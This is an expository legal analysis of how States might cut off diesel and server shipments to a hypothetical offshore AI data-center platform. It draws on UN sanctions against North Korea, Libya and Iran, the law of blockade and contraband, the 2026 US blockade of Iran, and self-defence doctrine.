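- **Bunkering.** Under Resolution 1874, States must stop their nationals, and anyone on their territory, from refuelling or servicing North Korean ships that they reasonably believe to be carrying banned cargo. The ban lifts once someone has inspected the ship and seized any banned goods, and it has a humanitarian exception. A suspect ship on a long voyage may therefore have to accept an inspection or go home.
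- **Transfers at sea.** Under Resolution 2375, States must forbid their nationals and their flagged ships to pass goods to or from North Korean-flagged ships at sea, if the goods are going to or coming from North Korea.
- **Refined fuel.** The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* limits North Korea to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year. Suppliers must report their sales every 30 days. The committee's secretary warns all States when the total reaches 75% and 90% of the limit, and at 95% everyone has to stop selling.
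- **Machinery.** Resolution 2397 also bans sales of goods in chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code. Those chapters include computers and chips, so North Korea could not lawfully import the platform's racks.
- **Ships in port.** States must seize and inspect any ship in their ports that they reasonably believe took part in banned trade. In their territorial waters they may do so but do not have to. They must also stop their companies insuring such ships, and remove the ships from their registers.

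The example platform would burn 500,000 barrels of diesel (about 67,000 tonnes) in roughly nine months, so it would need more refined fuel in a year than the Council allows a country of about 26 million people.

A ban on transfers at sea would work well against the platform, because every delivery of diesel is such a transfer. The drafters would have to mention structures as well as ships, or the operator could argue that the ban did not apply because a moored platform is not a ship.

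### Fuel and coal that got through

South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea's refined oil imports from China and Russia in 2025 were more than seven times the limit. The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026) reports the estimate, which a lawmaker made public, and says North Korea exported 1.5 million tonnes of coal that year, when no coal exports were permitted. Today.Az's *North Korea defies UN sanctions with 1.5 million tons of coal exports* (2026) puts the oil imports at over 3.5 million barrels and adds that North Korea tried to pass off its coal as Russian.

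These figures come from one government's intelligence, and outsiders cannot check them. Other evidence suggests the same trend. A human rights group in Seoul and the British research group Data Desk reported in June 2026 that the coal and mineral trade had recovered and used a shipping network running through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

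From 2009, a Panel of Experts traced ships and companies for the Security Council's North Korea sanctions committee and published its findings. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force because they have no end date. To remove them, Russia would have needed a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

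In October 2024, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do similar work outside the UN. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on information from those governments and on public sources, and the team notified 35 countries before publishing it. *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) reports that North Korea called the team a US-backed "ghost group". The team can still embarrass a shipowner or prompt national sanctions, but China and Russia can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel that the Council appointed.

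Patrols at sea mostly watch ships. In 2026, the New Zealand frigate *Te Mana* covered about 180,000 square nautical miles of the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea. It monitored seven suspect ships and broadcast 60 radio warnings, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*, which mentions no boardings. Crews of suspect ships switch off or falsify tracking signals, paint over the ships' names and adjust how low the ships sit in the water to hide whether they are loaded.

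Governments have had more success once they control the ship. South Korea seized the cargo ship *Prada* in March 2026 and took it to the port of Pyeongtaek. Satellite images had shown it loading coal in North Korea in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea seizes cargo vessel suspected of violating UN sanctions* (2026). Two months later, South Korea and its partners were still asking the UN to blacklist the *Prada* and six other ships. South Korea could seize the ship before the UN answered because Resolution 2397 lets each State act on its own reasonable suspicion. Cambodia has seized three ships with North Korean cargo, according to a US government memorandum described in The Korea Herald's *Cambodia seized 3 vessels carrying N. Korean cargo* (2026). The memorandum gives no names or dates and cites the seizures to justify continued aid to Cambodia.

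North Korea shares land borders with its two main suppliers, and both can veto Security Council measures against it. The platform has no land border, but if a resolution banning fuel deliveries required the flag State's consent for boarding, one large State could ignore the ban and keep the platform running indefinitely with tankers flying its flag.

### Arms for Libya and Operation Irini

A Security Council resolution can require States to seek the flag State's consent without making inspection depend on it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2292 (2016)* authorises States to inspect ships on the high seas off Libya if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the ships are carrying arms in breach of the Council's embargo. They must first make "good-faith efforts" to get the flag State's consent, but the inspection can go ahead if the flag State does not reply. On a plain reading,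 it can also go ahead after a refusal, because the resolution requires only an effort to get consent.

Under the resolution, the inspecting State may use "all measures commensurate to the specific circumstances", must seize any banned arms it finds, and may divert the ship to a port if the port State agrees. It must report to the sanctions committee on its grounds for the inspection and its efforts to obtain consent. Only warships and other government ships may carry out inspections, and they may not inspect ships with sovereign immunity. The Council stated that the resolution creates no customary law, which reassured governments that did not want a general right to board.

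The authorisation initially lasted 12 months, and the Security Council has renewed it repeatedly. European navies have used it most, since 2020 through Operation Irini. Besides enforcing the embargo, the EU tasked Irini with monitoring illegal oil exports from Libya, training the Libyan coastguard and watching for people smuggling. The EU can send ships and set their rules, but it cannot override the rights of a flag state such as Panama. For arms inspections, the authority to do so has to come from the Security Council. The flag checks on tankers that Irini began in 2026 rest instead on the right of visit.

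Irini's record shows that a strong flag State can stop an inspection even when there is a legal right to board. In November 2020, soldiers from the German frigate *Hamburg* boarded the Turkish-flagged *Roseline A* after Turkey had not answered a request for consent in time. When Turkey then protested, the soldiers stopped the search and left. Earlier that year, Turkish warships escorting the freighter *Cirkin* had prevented a Greek frigate from inspecting it.

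Smaller flag States have not resisted in the same way. In September 2020, Irini stopped and diverted the *Royal Diamond 7*, a Marshall Islands-flagged tanker carrying jet fuel, which it considered military material, from the United Arab Emirates to Benghazi. Fuel can therefore fall under an arms embargo if its likely use is military. Diesel for a commercial data center would not, so a resolution on the platform would have to list diesel.

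### The dispute over Iran

Even a binding resolution is much weaker if permanent members disagree about whether it is in effect. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, lifted most of the Council's sanctions on the country but made them unusually easy to restore. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old resolutions would come back into force after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Under this procedure, which diplomats call "snapback", a permanent member can veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

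Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return by six months also won four a week later. The sanctions came back on 27–28 September.

Russia and China reject this. They argue that the three European States had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its dispute procedure, so their complaint had no legal effect. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, and the old sanctions with it. The Europeans reply that they followed the text and that Iran had long since exceeded the deal's nuclear limits. No court has automatic authority to settle the dispute, so French port officials now have a duty to hold some cargo that Chinese officials regard as lawful trade.

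The revived Security Council resolutions on Iran give navies limited powers to stop ships. Resolution 1929 of 2010, the strictest of them, bans refuelling Iranian ships suspected of carrying prohibited goods, but requires the flag State's consent for inspections on the high seas. The US blockade of Iranian ports in 2026 therefore needed a different legal basis.

### Drafting a resolution on an offshore platform

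The legal threshold for a finding under Article 39 is low. The Council found a threat to the peace in oil shipments to Rhodesia in 1966 and in the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014, and no court routinely reviews such findings. Persuading the members to make a finding would be harder. They might quickly agree that a platform threatened the peace if it was helping someone design a biological weapon, but probably not if its operator had only escaped one country's AI rules.

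The customs chapters in the North Korean ban would be a poor model for the list of goods, because they cover everything from pumps to kettles and omit diesel. A simpler order would ban all supplies to a named platform and any replacement, with exceptions for food, medicine and safety equipment. The crew would still need some electricity. If lighting, fire pumps and living quarters drew 500 kilowatts, the engines would burn about 2.5 tonnes of diesel a day, or 75 tonnes a month. The Council could cap diesel deliveries at that amount. An operator who diverted all of it to computing could run about three of 330 racks.

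The boarding clause could follow Resolution 2292, but the area it covers would have to move with the platform instead of lying off a particular coast. The clause should also give the flag State a deadline to respond, such as the four hours in the Marshall Islands agreement, and allow boarding even if the flag State refuses. Because boarding powers do not normally extend to naval tankers, a separate paragraph should forbid all States from using their own ships to supply the platform. Nobody could board a naval tanker that broke this rule, but the government that sent it would be openly violating a Council decision.

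Other paragraphs of the resolution could repeat the North Korea sanctions rules on seizure in port, insurance and registration. Much of the enforcement would then not require a warship, since the platform's tanker has to load in a port every 40 days.

If the permanent members could agree on all this, they could also order Liberia to shut down the platform, or authorise navies to board it. Some of them might still prefer to cut off its supplies, which avoids a fight on board and gives the operator time to back down. But an operator that expected the ban could stockpile fuel before the Council passed it. The Council acted on Beira within days and on Iraqi shipping within three weeks, but it adopted Resolution 1540 about seven months after President Bush first publicly called for it. Seven months would be plenty of time to stockpile more than a year's diesel.

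Because of the veto, the outcome would depend mostly on who is behind the platform. The United States would probably protect an American company that it wanted to succeed, and China and Russia would probably protect platforms of their own. A platform that none of the five permanent members wanted would be a more realistic target. Not all five would have to vote for the resolution, since the Beira resolution passed with two of them abstaining.

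They would also have to decide whether to set an end date. A 12-month limit like Libya's might persuade China or Russia to abstain, but either could then end the boarding power by vetoing its renewal. Without an end date, the ban would last until the Council voted to lift it, and any permanent member could veto that.

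## Blockade and contraband in armed conflict

In an armed conflict, a warship may stop a Panamanian tanker on the high seas without Panama's consent or a Security Council mandate. This power comes from the law of naval warfare, under its rules on blockade and contraband. A belligerent, meaning a State fighting in the conflict, may blockade its enemy's coast and turn away every ship. It may also capture contraband, which is cargo bound for the enemy that could help it fight. A government that merely objects to an offshore data center is not a belligerent, so it can use neither power. But if the data center works for a State at war, that State's enemy may be able to use these powers against the ships that supply it.

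Most of these rules are customary. The Paris Declaration of 1856 has one sentence on blockade, and the more detailed London Declaration of 1909 never entered into force. Lawyers therefore rely on restatements by groups of experts, mainly the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) and the Newport Manual (second edition, 2025), published by the US Naval War College. Neither manual binds States, and the two differ on how far a blockade must spare civilians.

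### The conditions of a lawful blockade

A blockade stops all movement by sea to or from a port or coast that the enemy owns or occupies, according to *Blockade*, a reference page of the International Committee of the Red Cross. It requires an armed conflict, but not a formal declaration of war. RUSI's *The ‘US blockade’ of Iran* treats the United States and Iran as being at war for this purpose even though Congress never declared it. A single clash may not be enough. The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) reports that it is unsettled whether all of the law of naval warfare, including the rules on capturing neutral ships, applies as soon as one State uses force against another.

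The blockading State must declare the blockade and notify all other States. The declaration must give the blockade's starting date, duration, location and extent, and the period in which neutral ships may leave. The State must give the same notice of any later extension or suspension.

The blockade must also be effective. This rule dates from 1856 and targeted "paper blockades", which governments announced without sending enough ships to enforce them. The warships no longer have to sit just off the coast, and a blockade can still be effective if a few ships get through. *A Blockade by the Book* (Rogiers, 2026) quotes the Newport Manual's test, which is a "sufficient degree of probability of capture".

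A blockade must also be impartial, which means the navy must treat ships of every flag alike. It cannot let an ally's tankers through while turning back everyone else's. The navy must also leave the ports and coasts of neutral States open.

The San Remo and Newport manuals differ most on civilians. The San Remo Manual forbids a blockade whose sole purpose is to starve the population, or whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If civilians lack food, the blockading State must let food through, though it may search the ships. The Newport Manual rejects the excessive-harm test because it does not regard a blockade as an attack. According to the Lieber Institute, the Newport Manual also finds no customary duty to let food through; at most, a State may not arbitrarily refuse relief from a qualifying humanitarian organisation. The US Defense Department's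 manual agrees with San Remo on excessive harm, as Rogiers notes, so a cautious navy would follow the stricter rule.

If a blockade meets these conditions, warships may capture a merchant ship that they reasonably believe is breaching it. They may attack the ship only if it clearly resists capture after a warning.

A State can satisfy every condition for a blockade and still have no right to impose one. Article 3(c) of the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression (Resolution 3314) lists the blockade of another State's ports or coasts as an act of aggression. The blockading State therefore needs a justification for using force, either self-defence or Security Council authorization. The San Remo Manual applies its rules equally to both sides, whoever started the war, because it treats the conduct of a war as a separate question from the right to fight it. Raina (2026) points out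 in *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare* that this leaves open whether an aggressor may use wartime powers against neutral ships.

### How contraband differs

The San Remo Manual defines contraband as goods that are ultimately destined for territory under enemy control and may be of use in armed conflict. The belligerent must first publish a reasonably specific list of contraband. The list cannot include goods such as medical supplies, religious objects and, in general, food and clothing for civilians. Raina identifies four main differences between contraband rules and blockade.

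| | Blockade | Contraband |
|---|---|---|
| What the navy may stop | Ships going to or from the enemy's coast, whatever they carry | Listed goods going to the enemy; never its exports |
| Where | At or near the blockade line | Anywhere outside neutral waters |
| How continuously | Without a break | Whenever the navy chooses |
| Goods travelling through a neutral port | Traditionally exempt | Liable to capture if they are weapons; disputed for dual-use goods |

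If a warship's crew reasonably suspects that a neutral ship is carrying contraband, they may visit and search it, or divert it to a port if a search at sea would be unsafe or impossible. This power is much broader than the peacetime right of visit, because reasonable suspicion about the cargo is enough to justify a search.

If the team finds contraband, the warship takes the vessel as a prize. A prize court, a national court that applies international law to wartime captures, then decides whether the capture was lawful. The captor becomes the owner only if the court rules in its favour. Few such courts have sat since the Second World War, so a State that captured a tanker today might have to revive one.

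The last row of the table depends on an old distinction between absolute contraband, such as missiles, which is useful mainly in war, and conditional contraband, such as fuel, which also has civilian uses. Under the London Declaration, a navy could capture conditional contraband only if it was going to the enemy's armed forces or government. Showing that the import would free other supplies for the army was not enough. The Declaration also let a navy capture absolute contraband bound for a neutral port if the goods would later travel on to the enemy. This rule, known as continuous voyage, did not extend to conditional contraband.

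According to both manuals, the two world wars ended the distinction. Raina doubts this, because the belligerents often justified their wider seizures as reprisals for the enemy's violations, and lawyers were still unsure after 1945 whether the old rule applied.

A neutral government does not have to stop its companies from selling contraband. Panama could let a private tanker carry diesel to a belligerent without violating neutrality, but the owner would risk losing the cargo and perhaps the ship.

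### The Cuban "quarantine" of 1962

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a "quarantine", and the US Navy began enforcing it on 24 October. The quarantine covered missiles, bombers, warheads and their supporting equipment. It did not cover fuel, and the navy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* continue after it identified itself. On 26 October, sailors boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-flagged freighter under Soviet charter, found no weapons and let it continue to Cuba. Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after the Soviet Union had withdrawn the missiles and agreed to remove its bombers.

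Kennedy avoided the word "blockade" partly because it implied a state of war. State Department lawyers chose not to rely on self-defence, since nobody had attacked. They instead cited a resolution of the Organization of American States (OAS) recommending that members take measures, including armed force, to keep the weapons out. The UN Charter lets regional organisations deal with threats to the peace.

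The main objection was that Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. The American lawyers replied that the quarantine was not enforcement action under the Charter because the OAS had only recommended it. This argument is weak, since it would let any regional group license the use of force at sea by phrasing its decision as advice. No court ruled on the claim, and the quarantine's success is little evidence that it was legal.

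A group of States that wanted to stop AI racks from reaching an offshore platform might find the model attractive because it targets one kind of cargo and lets other trade through. They would face the same objection, and their case would be weaker because the platform would have no nuclear missiles aimed at them.

### Gaza and the Palmer report

Israel declared a naval blockade of Gaza on 3 January 2009, during fighting with Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory. Israel said the blockade was meant to keep out weapons. On 31 May 2010, about 70 nautical miles from land, Israeli forces boarded six ships that were trying to break the blockade. They killed nine people on the largest ship, the *Mavi Marmara*, and a tenth died later.

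The UN Secretary-General appointed a panel under Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, which reported in 2011. It found that the blockade was a legitimate security measure and met the requirements of international law. The boarding was not lawful in every respect, however, because the panel also found that Israel had used excessive force, boarded a long way from the blockaded area and given no final warning immediately beforehand.

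Critics objected mainly to the harm to civilians. In 2010, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council had concluded that the blockade was unlawful because it was part of a wider closure that punished Gaza's population. The Palmer panel disagreed, partly because it assessed the naval blockade separately from the restrictions at land crossings, and Gaza had no port for large cargo ships. Rogiers cites a study in which the lawyer Eyal Benvenisti instead proposes weighing all the damage to civilians against the military purpose. That approach is fairer to people who cannot get supplies by sea or land, but it makes a naval commander's decision depend on policies the commander does not control.

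Gaza was also an awkward case because blockade law developed for wars between States, but the panel treated the conflict as international for this purpose. Its reasoning could support a blockade of territory that an armed group holds, but Hamas, unlike a technology company, was fighting a war and controlled a coast. The panel was also not a court, and its Turkish member rejected its finding on the blockade.

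### The US blockade of Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping a few days later. On 12 April, President Trump announced a blockade of all ships entering or leaving the strait. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, announced a much narrower blockade in *U.S. to Blockade Ships Entering or Exiting Iranian Ports* (2026). From 13 April, American forces would stop ships of all nations going to or from Iranian ports but leave traffic to other ports alone. Rogiers considers this change decisive because six neutral States have major ports inside the Gulf, and a blockade of the strait would have closed those ports too.

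The United States suspended the blockade on 18 June, after the two governments agreed to the Islamabad Memorandum. *U.S. Intensifies Sanctions on Iranian Shipping Network as Naval Blockade Resumes* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the agreement broke down after new attacks on merchant ships, and that enforcement resumed on 14 July.

Neutral ships in the area have to prove that they are not trading with Iran. In October, JMIC (2026), the Joint Maritime Information Center, which passes naval notices to merchant crews, listed the documents that American forces may ask to see:

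- customs clearance from the last port
- the bill of lading, which describes the cargo
- the ship's certificate of registry
- a signed letter from the ship's agent at the next port
- a berth booking there
- receipts or contracts for any fuel, spare parts, repairs or crew changes planned there

Similar checks on a tanker bound for an offshore platform would quickly expose a false destination, because the captain would have no berth booking to show.

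On 18 November, the United States extended its blockade of Iran. A ship that takes on Iranian cargo from another vessel at sea may now count as evading the blockade, even if it has never been near Iran. Under the advisory quoted in Reuters' *U.S. Targets Ship-to-Ship Transfers in Expanded Iran Maritime Blockade* (2026), American forces may capture such ships or send them to the Iranian port where the cargo came from. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Naval Blockade Now Covers Vessels That Load Iranian Cargo at Sea* (2026) reports a warning that crews who do not comply at once may face "disabling or destructive fire".

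The blockade has cut Iran's exports sharply. Shipping sources told Reuters that crude exports had been near a standstill for months, though Iran had shipped some liquefied petroleum gas and jet fuel since July. The blockade seemed less effective at first. By 20 April, the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List had counted at least 26 shadow-fleet vessels crossing in both directions, although many may have passed through the strait without crossing the blockade line further out.

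By 11 June, American forces enforcing the blockade had redirected 135 ships and disabled nine, according to Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026). An enforcement attack on a tanker registered in Palau killed three Indian sailors.

Rogiers finds that the port blockade meets each condition for legality. The United States declared it, gave neutral ships 24 hours to leave, enforced it against ships under several flags and allowed humanitarian cargo through after inspection. His finding on impartiality is provisional because the United States has not published a full list of the ships it turned back. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* also considers the port blockade sound under the law of naval warfare. SCSPI's *Why the U.S. “Blockade” of Iran Lacks Legal Foundation* objects that neutral ships must keep their right to pass through the strait.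 This objection is strong against Trump's first announcement but weak against the operation CENTCOM described.

The article on the UN Charter argues that the American attack on Iran was unlawful, so the blockade was too, however carefully the navy ran it. Firing on neutral ships may also count as attacking the countries whose flags they fly. The United States claimed a right of self-defence in 1987 after an Iranian missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker. By the same reasoning, the missile that an American aircraft fired into the engine room of the Gambian-flagged *Lian Star* in May 2026 was an attack on Gambia, which had done nothing to the United States. Defenders of the blockade can answer that the law of blockade has long allowed force against ships that refuse to stop. Just Security replies that those rules predate the Charter, which contains no exception for them.

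These lawyers disagree less than it seems, because Rogiers expressly leaves aside whether the United States had the right to go to war. The port blockade probably complied with the rules on how to run a blockade. Lawyers still dispute whether those rules can justify firing on a neutral ship, and the objection is strongest when the war itself is unlawful.

The worldwide measures have less support. In April, the United States claimed a right to board Iranian ships, ships suspected of carrying contraband and ships under American sanctions anywhere outside neutral waters. The claim over Iranian ships is well founded, since a belligerent may capture enemy ships anywhere outside neutral waters. But a US Treasury listing does not create a wartime right to board a ship. Contraband law applies to goods going to the enemy, so it does not cover Iranian oil on its way to China. The *Tifani*, which American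 forces seized in the Indian Ocean, had loaded its oil and left Iran before the blockade was announced, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area*.

The November extension is hard to fit into either body of law. The receiving ship has not crossed the blockade line, and Raina argues that a navy may enforce a blockade only in the area where its ships operate. The United States can argue that the receiving ship is completing another vessel's breach. If other governments accepted that argument, a navy could enforce a blockade against a cargo anywhere in the world, which the London Declaration was meant to prevent.

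### A privately owned platform on the high seas

These rules do not allow a navy to surround the example platform in peacetime. According to Lawfare, a State can impose a blockade only against an enemy State during an armed conflict. The platform's operator is a company that is not a party to any armed conflict, and putting armed guards on deck would not change that.

The platform also has no coast. Even if the law treats it as an artificial island, UNCLOS gives such islands no territorial sea. A navy that turned back tankers supplying the platform would be interfering with Panamanian ships on the high seas, even if it called the operation a quarantine.

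A war between two other States would change little if the platform took no part in it. A belligerent could search a supply ship that it reasonably suspected of heading for its enemy, but it would have to let the ship go once it found that the fuel was for a neutral business.

A blockade could still affect the platform indirectly. An operator that bought diesel from a blockaded port would have to buy it elsewhere, and no tanker could lawfully reach a platform floating just off the enemy's coast, inside the blockaded area. But a tanker sailing from a neutral port to a platform 500 nautical miles offshore would not cross the blockade line.

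### When the platform can be captured or attacked

If a State at war uses the platform to analyse intelligence and plan strikes, its enemy may be able to capture the platform, attack it, or intercept its supplies. The table shows how the San Remo Manual applies to a platform that counts as a ship and is outside neutral waters.

| Platform's link to the State at war | May the enemy capture it? | May the enemy attack it? |
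|---|---|---|
| The armed forces own it or have exclusive control, and use it for non-commercial service | Yes | Yes |
| A company owns it, and it flies that State's flag | Yes, because of the flag | Only if it is a military objective |
| It flies a neutral flag but works under that State's charter or orders | Yes | Only if it assists the armed forces or intelligence system, or otherwise contributes to military action |
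| It flies a neutral flag and sells some computing to that State's civilians | Not for that reason | No |

The capture rules are written for vessels, so it is less certain how they apply to a moored installation. Under the test for attack, any object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

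A platform used to pick missile targets clearly meets the first half of this test. The second half depends on whether the military could do the same work elsewhere. If it could switch the software to data centers at home within an hour, sinking the platform might gain the enemy very little. If the platform's 24,000 chips were most of what the military had, the enemy would gain a large advantage.

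The answer is less clear if the platform only earns money for the war, for instance by selling computing abroad and paying tax on the profits. The United States holds that objects which sustain an enemy's war effort can be military objectives. According to the Lieber Institute, the Newport Manual applies similar reasoning to the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which it considers lawful targets if Ukraine was behind the 2022 explosions. Raina reports that the San Remo drafters found no such rule in State practice, and that Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the idea in a criminal case over the pipelines. The narrower view, which excludes objects that only help to fund a war, is safer because almost any profitable business does that, and the American view would therefore leave few commercial data centers protected.

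Even if the platform is a military objective, the attacker must take precautions and call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The crew might be civilian technicians, and a hospital might rent some of the racks. An attack could also spill up to 10,000 tonnes of diesel. Capturing a fuel tanker would be slower but avoid most of this harm.

### Whether its fuel and chips are contraband

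The American contraband list for Iran already covers most of what an offshore data center needs. The notice of 16 April 2026, which JMIC (2026) passed on to shipping, lists refined petroleum products, integrated circuits, computing systems and power generation equipment as conditional contraband. The navy may capture computing systems only when circumstances point to use in military command and control, intelligence systems or cyber warfare. That would include server racks for a data center used to plan strikes, but not for one running a commercial chatbot.

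The fuel is easier to classify. If the armed forces run the platform, its diesel goes straight to them and so meets even the strict rule of 1909. If the platform is commercial and only its profits support the war, it is doubtful that its fuel is contraband, for the same reason that it is doubtful the platform can be attacked. The American notice justifies taking petroleum partly on the ground that it helps "Iran's war-sustaining economy", which Raina calls manifestly unlawful.

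The American list covers goods bound for territory that Iran owns or occupies, and the San Remo Manual also refers to enemy-controlled territory. A platform on the high seas is not territory, so the owner of a captured tanker could argue in a prize court that diesel bound for the platform was never contraband, however useful it was to the enemy. The London Declaration avoided this problem by including goods bound for the enemy's armed forces, wherever they were. A State planning to intercept supplies to an offshore platform should use that wording in its list.

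With such a list in place, a warship that met the Panamanian tanker heading for the platform could stop it, check its papers and cargo, and take it to port as a prize. A neutral naval escort would not prevent this, because the San Remo Manual exempts escorted ships from search only if they are bound for a neutral port, and the enemy's platform is not one. If the tanker refused to stop after a warning, the warship could fire on it. A tanker that regularly refuelled a navy-run platform might count as an auxiliary to the enemy's forces, in which case the warship could attack it even if it had not refused to stop.

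The racks could be harder to seize. If they travelled through Singapore, the belligerent would have to rely on the doctrine of continuous voyage to seize them on the first leg. Since computing systems are conditional contraband, under the older rule the navy would have to wait until the racks left Singapore for the platform. Under the manuals' view, it could seize them earlier if it had evidence of their final destination.

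Intercepting these supplies would take far fewer ships than a blockade. According to Rogiers, the United States was using more than 15,000 personnel and over 200 aircraft and warships against Iran by June 2026. One or two warships near the platform could intercept each tanker as it arrived, and the law would not require them to stay between deliveries.

A platform in a neutral State's waters would be harder to reach. In a neutral EEZ, the belligerent may still act, but it must have due regard for the coastal State's rights and installations. In the territorial sea, it may not search, capture or attack anything. The coastal State has duties there too, because the Hague rules of 1907 forbid belligerents to use neutral waters as a base for naval operations or to set up equipment there for communicating with their forces. If the coastal State lets the platform keep operating, the opposing belligerent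 must notify that State and give it reasonable time to act. The opposing belligerent may then use the force strictly necessary to deal with the platform, but only if the platform remains a serious and immediate threat and no other timely remedy exists.

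## Self-defence, necessity and countermeasures

A government may want to stop the Panamanian tanker when Panama has refused consent, the Security Council has not acted and nobody is at war. It could still claim self-defence, which allows force against an armed attack, or necessity, which excuses breaking a rule to prevent a grave peril. It could also call the boarding a countermeasure, which is a breach of its own duties in response to another State's breach. The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, by the UN's International Law Commission, set out the rules on necessity and countermeasures. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law.

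### When stopping a ship becomes a use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids States from threatening or using force against each other. Police at sea carry weapons, so lawyers need a way to distinguish law enforcement from military force, which a State cannot justify as a countermeasure.

The 2007 arbitration award in *Guyana/Suriname* dealt with this distinction. Guyana had licensed an oil company, CGX, to explore a stretch of continental shelf that Suriname also claimed. One night in June 2000, two Surinamese patrol boats shone their searchlights on CGX's rig and ordered it by radio to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences, and the crew left.

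Suriname called this ordinary law enforcement. Its mining law punished unlicensed work with up to two years in prison, and officials had consulted the attorney general beforehand. One of the captains, who had done at least 30 patrols, said the operation was much like expelling unlicensed fishing boats. The officer who gave the order said he had no instructions to use force and no suitable weapons. He had also extended the deadline to 24 hours.

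The tribunal accepted that officers enforcing the law may use force if it is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary. But it found that this order was an explicit threat of force and "seemed more akin to a threat of military action". It relied mainly on how the rig's managers understood the order, so the officer's private intention to do nothing did not help Suriname. Guyana received no damages because it had not proved its losses.

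The award gives little guidance on what the patrol should have said instead. International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname Arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* also calls it controversial that a tribunal set up under UNCLOS ruled on a breach of the UN Charter.

In 1998, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) took a broader view of enforcement, describing boarding, inspection, arrest and minimum force as normal parts of enforcing fishing rules. The case arose after Canadian officers boarded the *Estai*, a Spanish trawler, on the high seas in 1995. But the Court was only interpreting the limits that Canada had set on the Court's jurisdiction, and never decided whether the boarding was lawful.

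A coast guard crew that names the law it is enforcing, signals the tanker to stop and boards with minimum force will probably look like police, even if it lacks jurisdiction. A frigate that tells the tanker to turn back or face the consequences is much closer to what Suriname did. Either act would breach Panama's rights unless the State had a legal ground for it, but the frigate's order might also breach the UN Charter.

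### What counts as an armed attack

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending State must report to the Council immediately. Under customary law, its response must also be necessary and proportionate.

In the 1980s, the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's government, mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. It said it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly arming other rebels. The ICJ rejected this justification in *Nicaragua* in 1986. It held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. Sending armed bands across a border can qualify, but giving rebels weapons or logistical support does not, though it may be unlawful for other reasons. By the same reasoning, delivering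 diesel to a data center is not an armed attack.

*Oil Platforms*, decided by the ICJ in 2003, concerned American attacks on structures at sea. The United States destroyed several Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City* in 1987 and a mine damaged an American warship in 1988. It argued that Iranian forces used the platforms to watch shipping and support attacks. The Court held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible for the missile and the mine, and that it had not done so. The United States also complained about a mine that hit the *Texaco Caribbean*, but the Court did not count this as an attack on the United States because the ship, whoever owned it, did not fly the American flag.

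The Court was not persuaded that attacking the platforms was necessary either, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on them. It also found the 1988 attacks disproportionate because they were part of a much larger operation against Iran's navy. The Court still rejected Iran's claim for compensation because it found that the United States had not broken the trade treaty on which the claim depended.

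Suppose the operator of the example platform used its AI to launch a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals and killed hundreds of people. The scale and effects could make this an armed attack. The victim state would need evidence that the attack came from the platform and would have to show that stopping the platform's fuel tanker was necessary. Stopping the fuel would be easier to defend as proportionate than sinking the platform.

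States disagree on whether a victim State may use force in self-defence against a private group when no government is behind the attack. The United States and some others say it may, if the State responsible for the group is unwilling or unable to stop it. That argument concerns Liberia, whose flag the platform flies. Panama has attacked nobody and could object to any force against its tanker.

### Acting before an attack

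The usual test for anticipatory self-defence comes from a British attack on a supply ship. In December 1837, the American steamer *Caroline* was carrying men and supplies to rebels who held an island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American shore at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died.

US Secretary of State Daniel Webster said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing excessive. In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted these requirements and argued that Britain had met them, though he regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time.

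Many governments now cite the *Caroline* test to justify striking first when an attack is about to happen. Others hold that Article 51 allows self-defence only once an attack has begun. The ICJ left the question open in *Nicaragua* because neither side had raised it.

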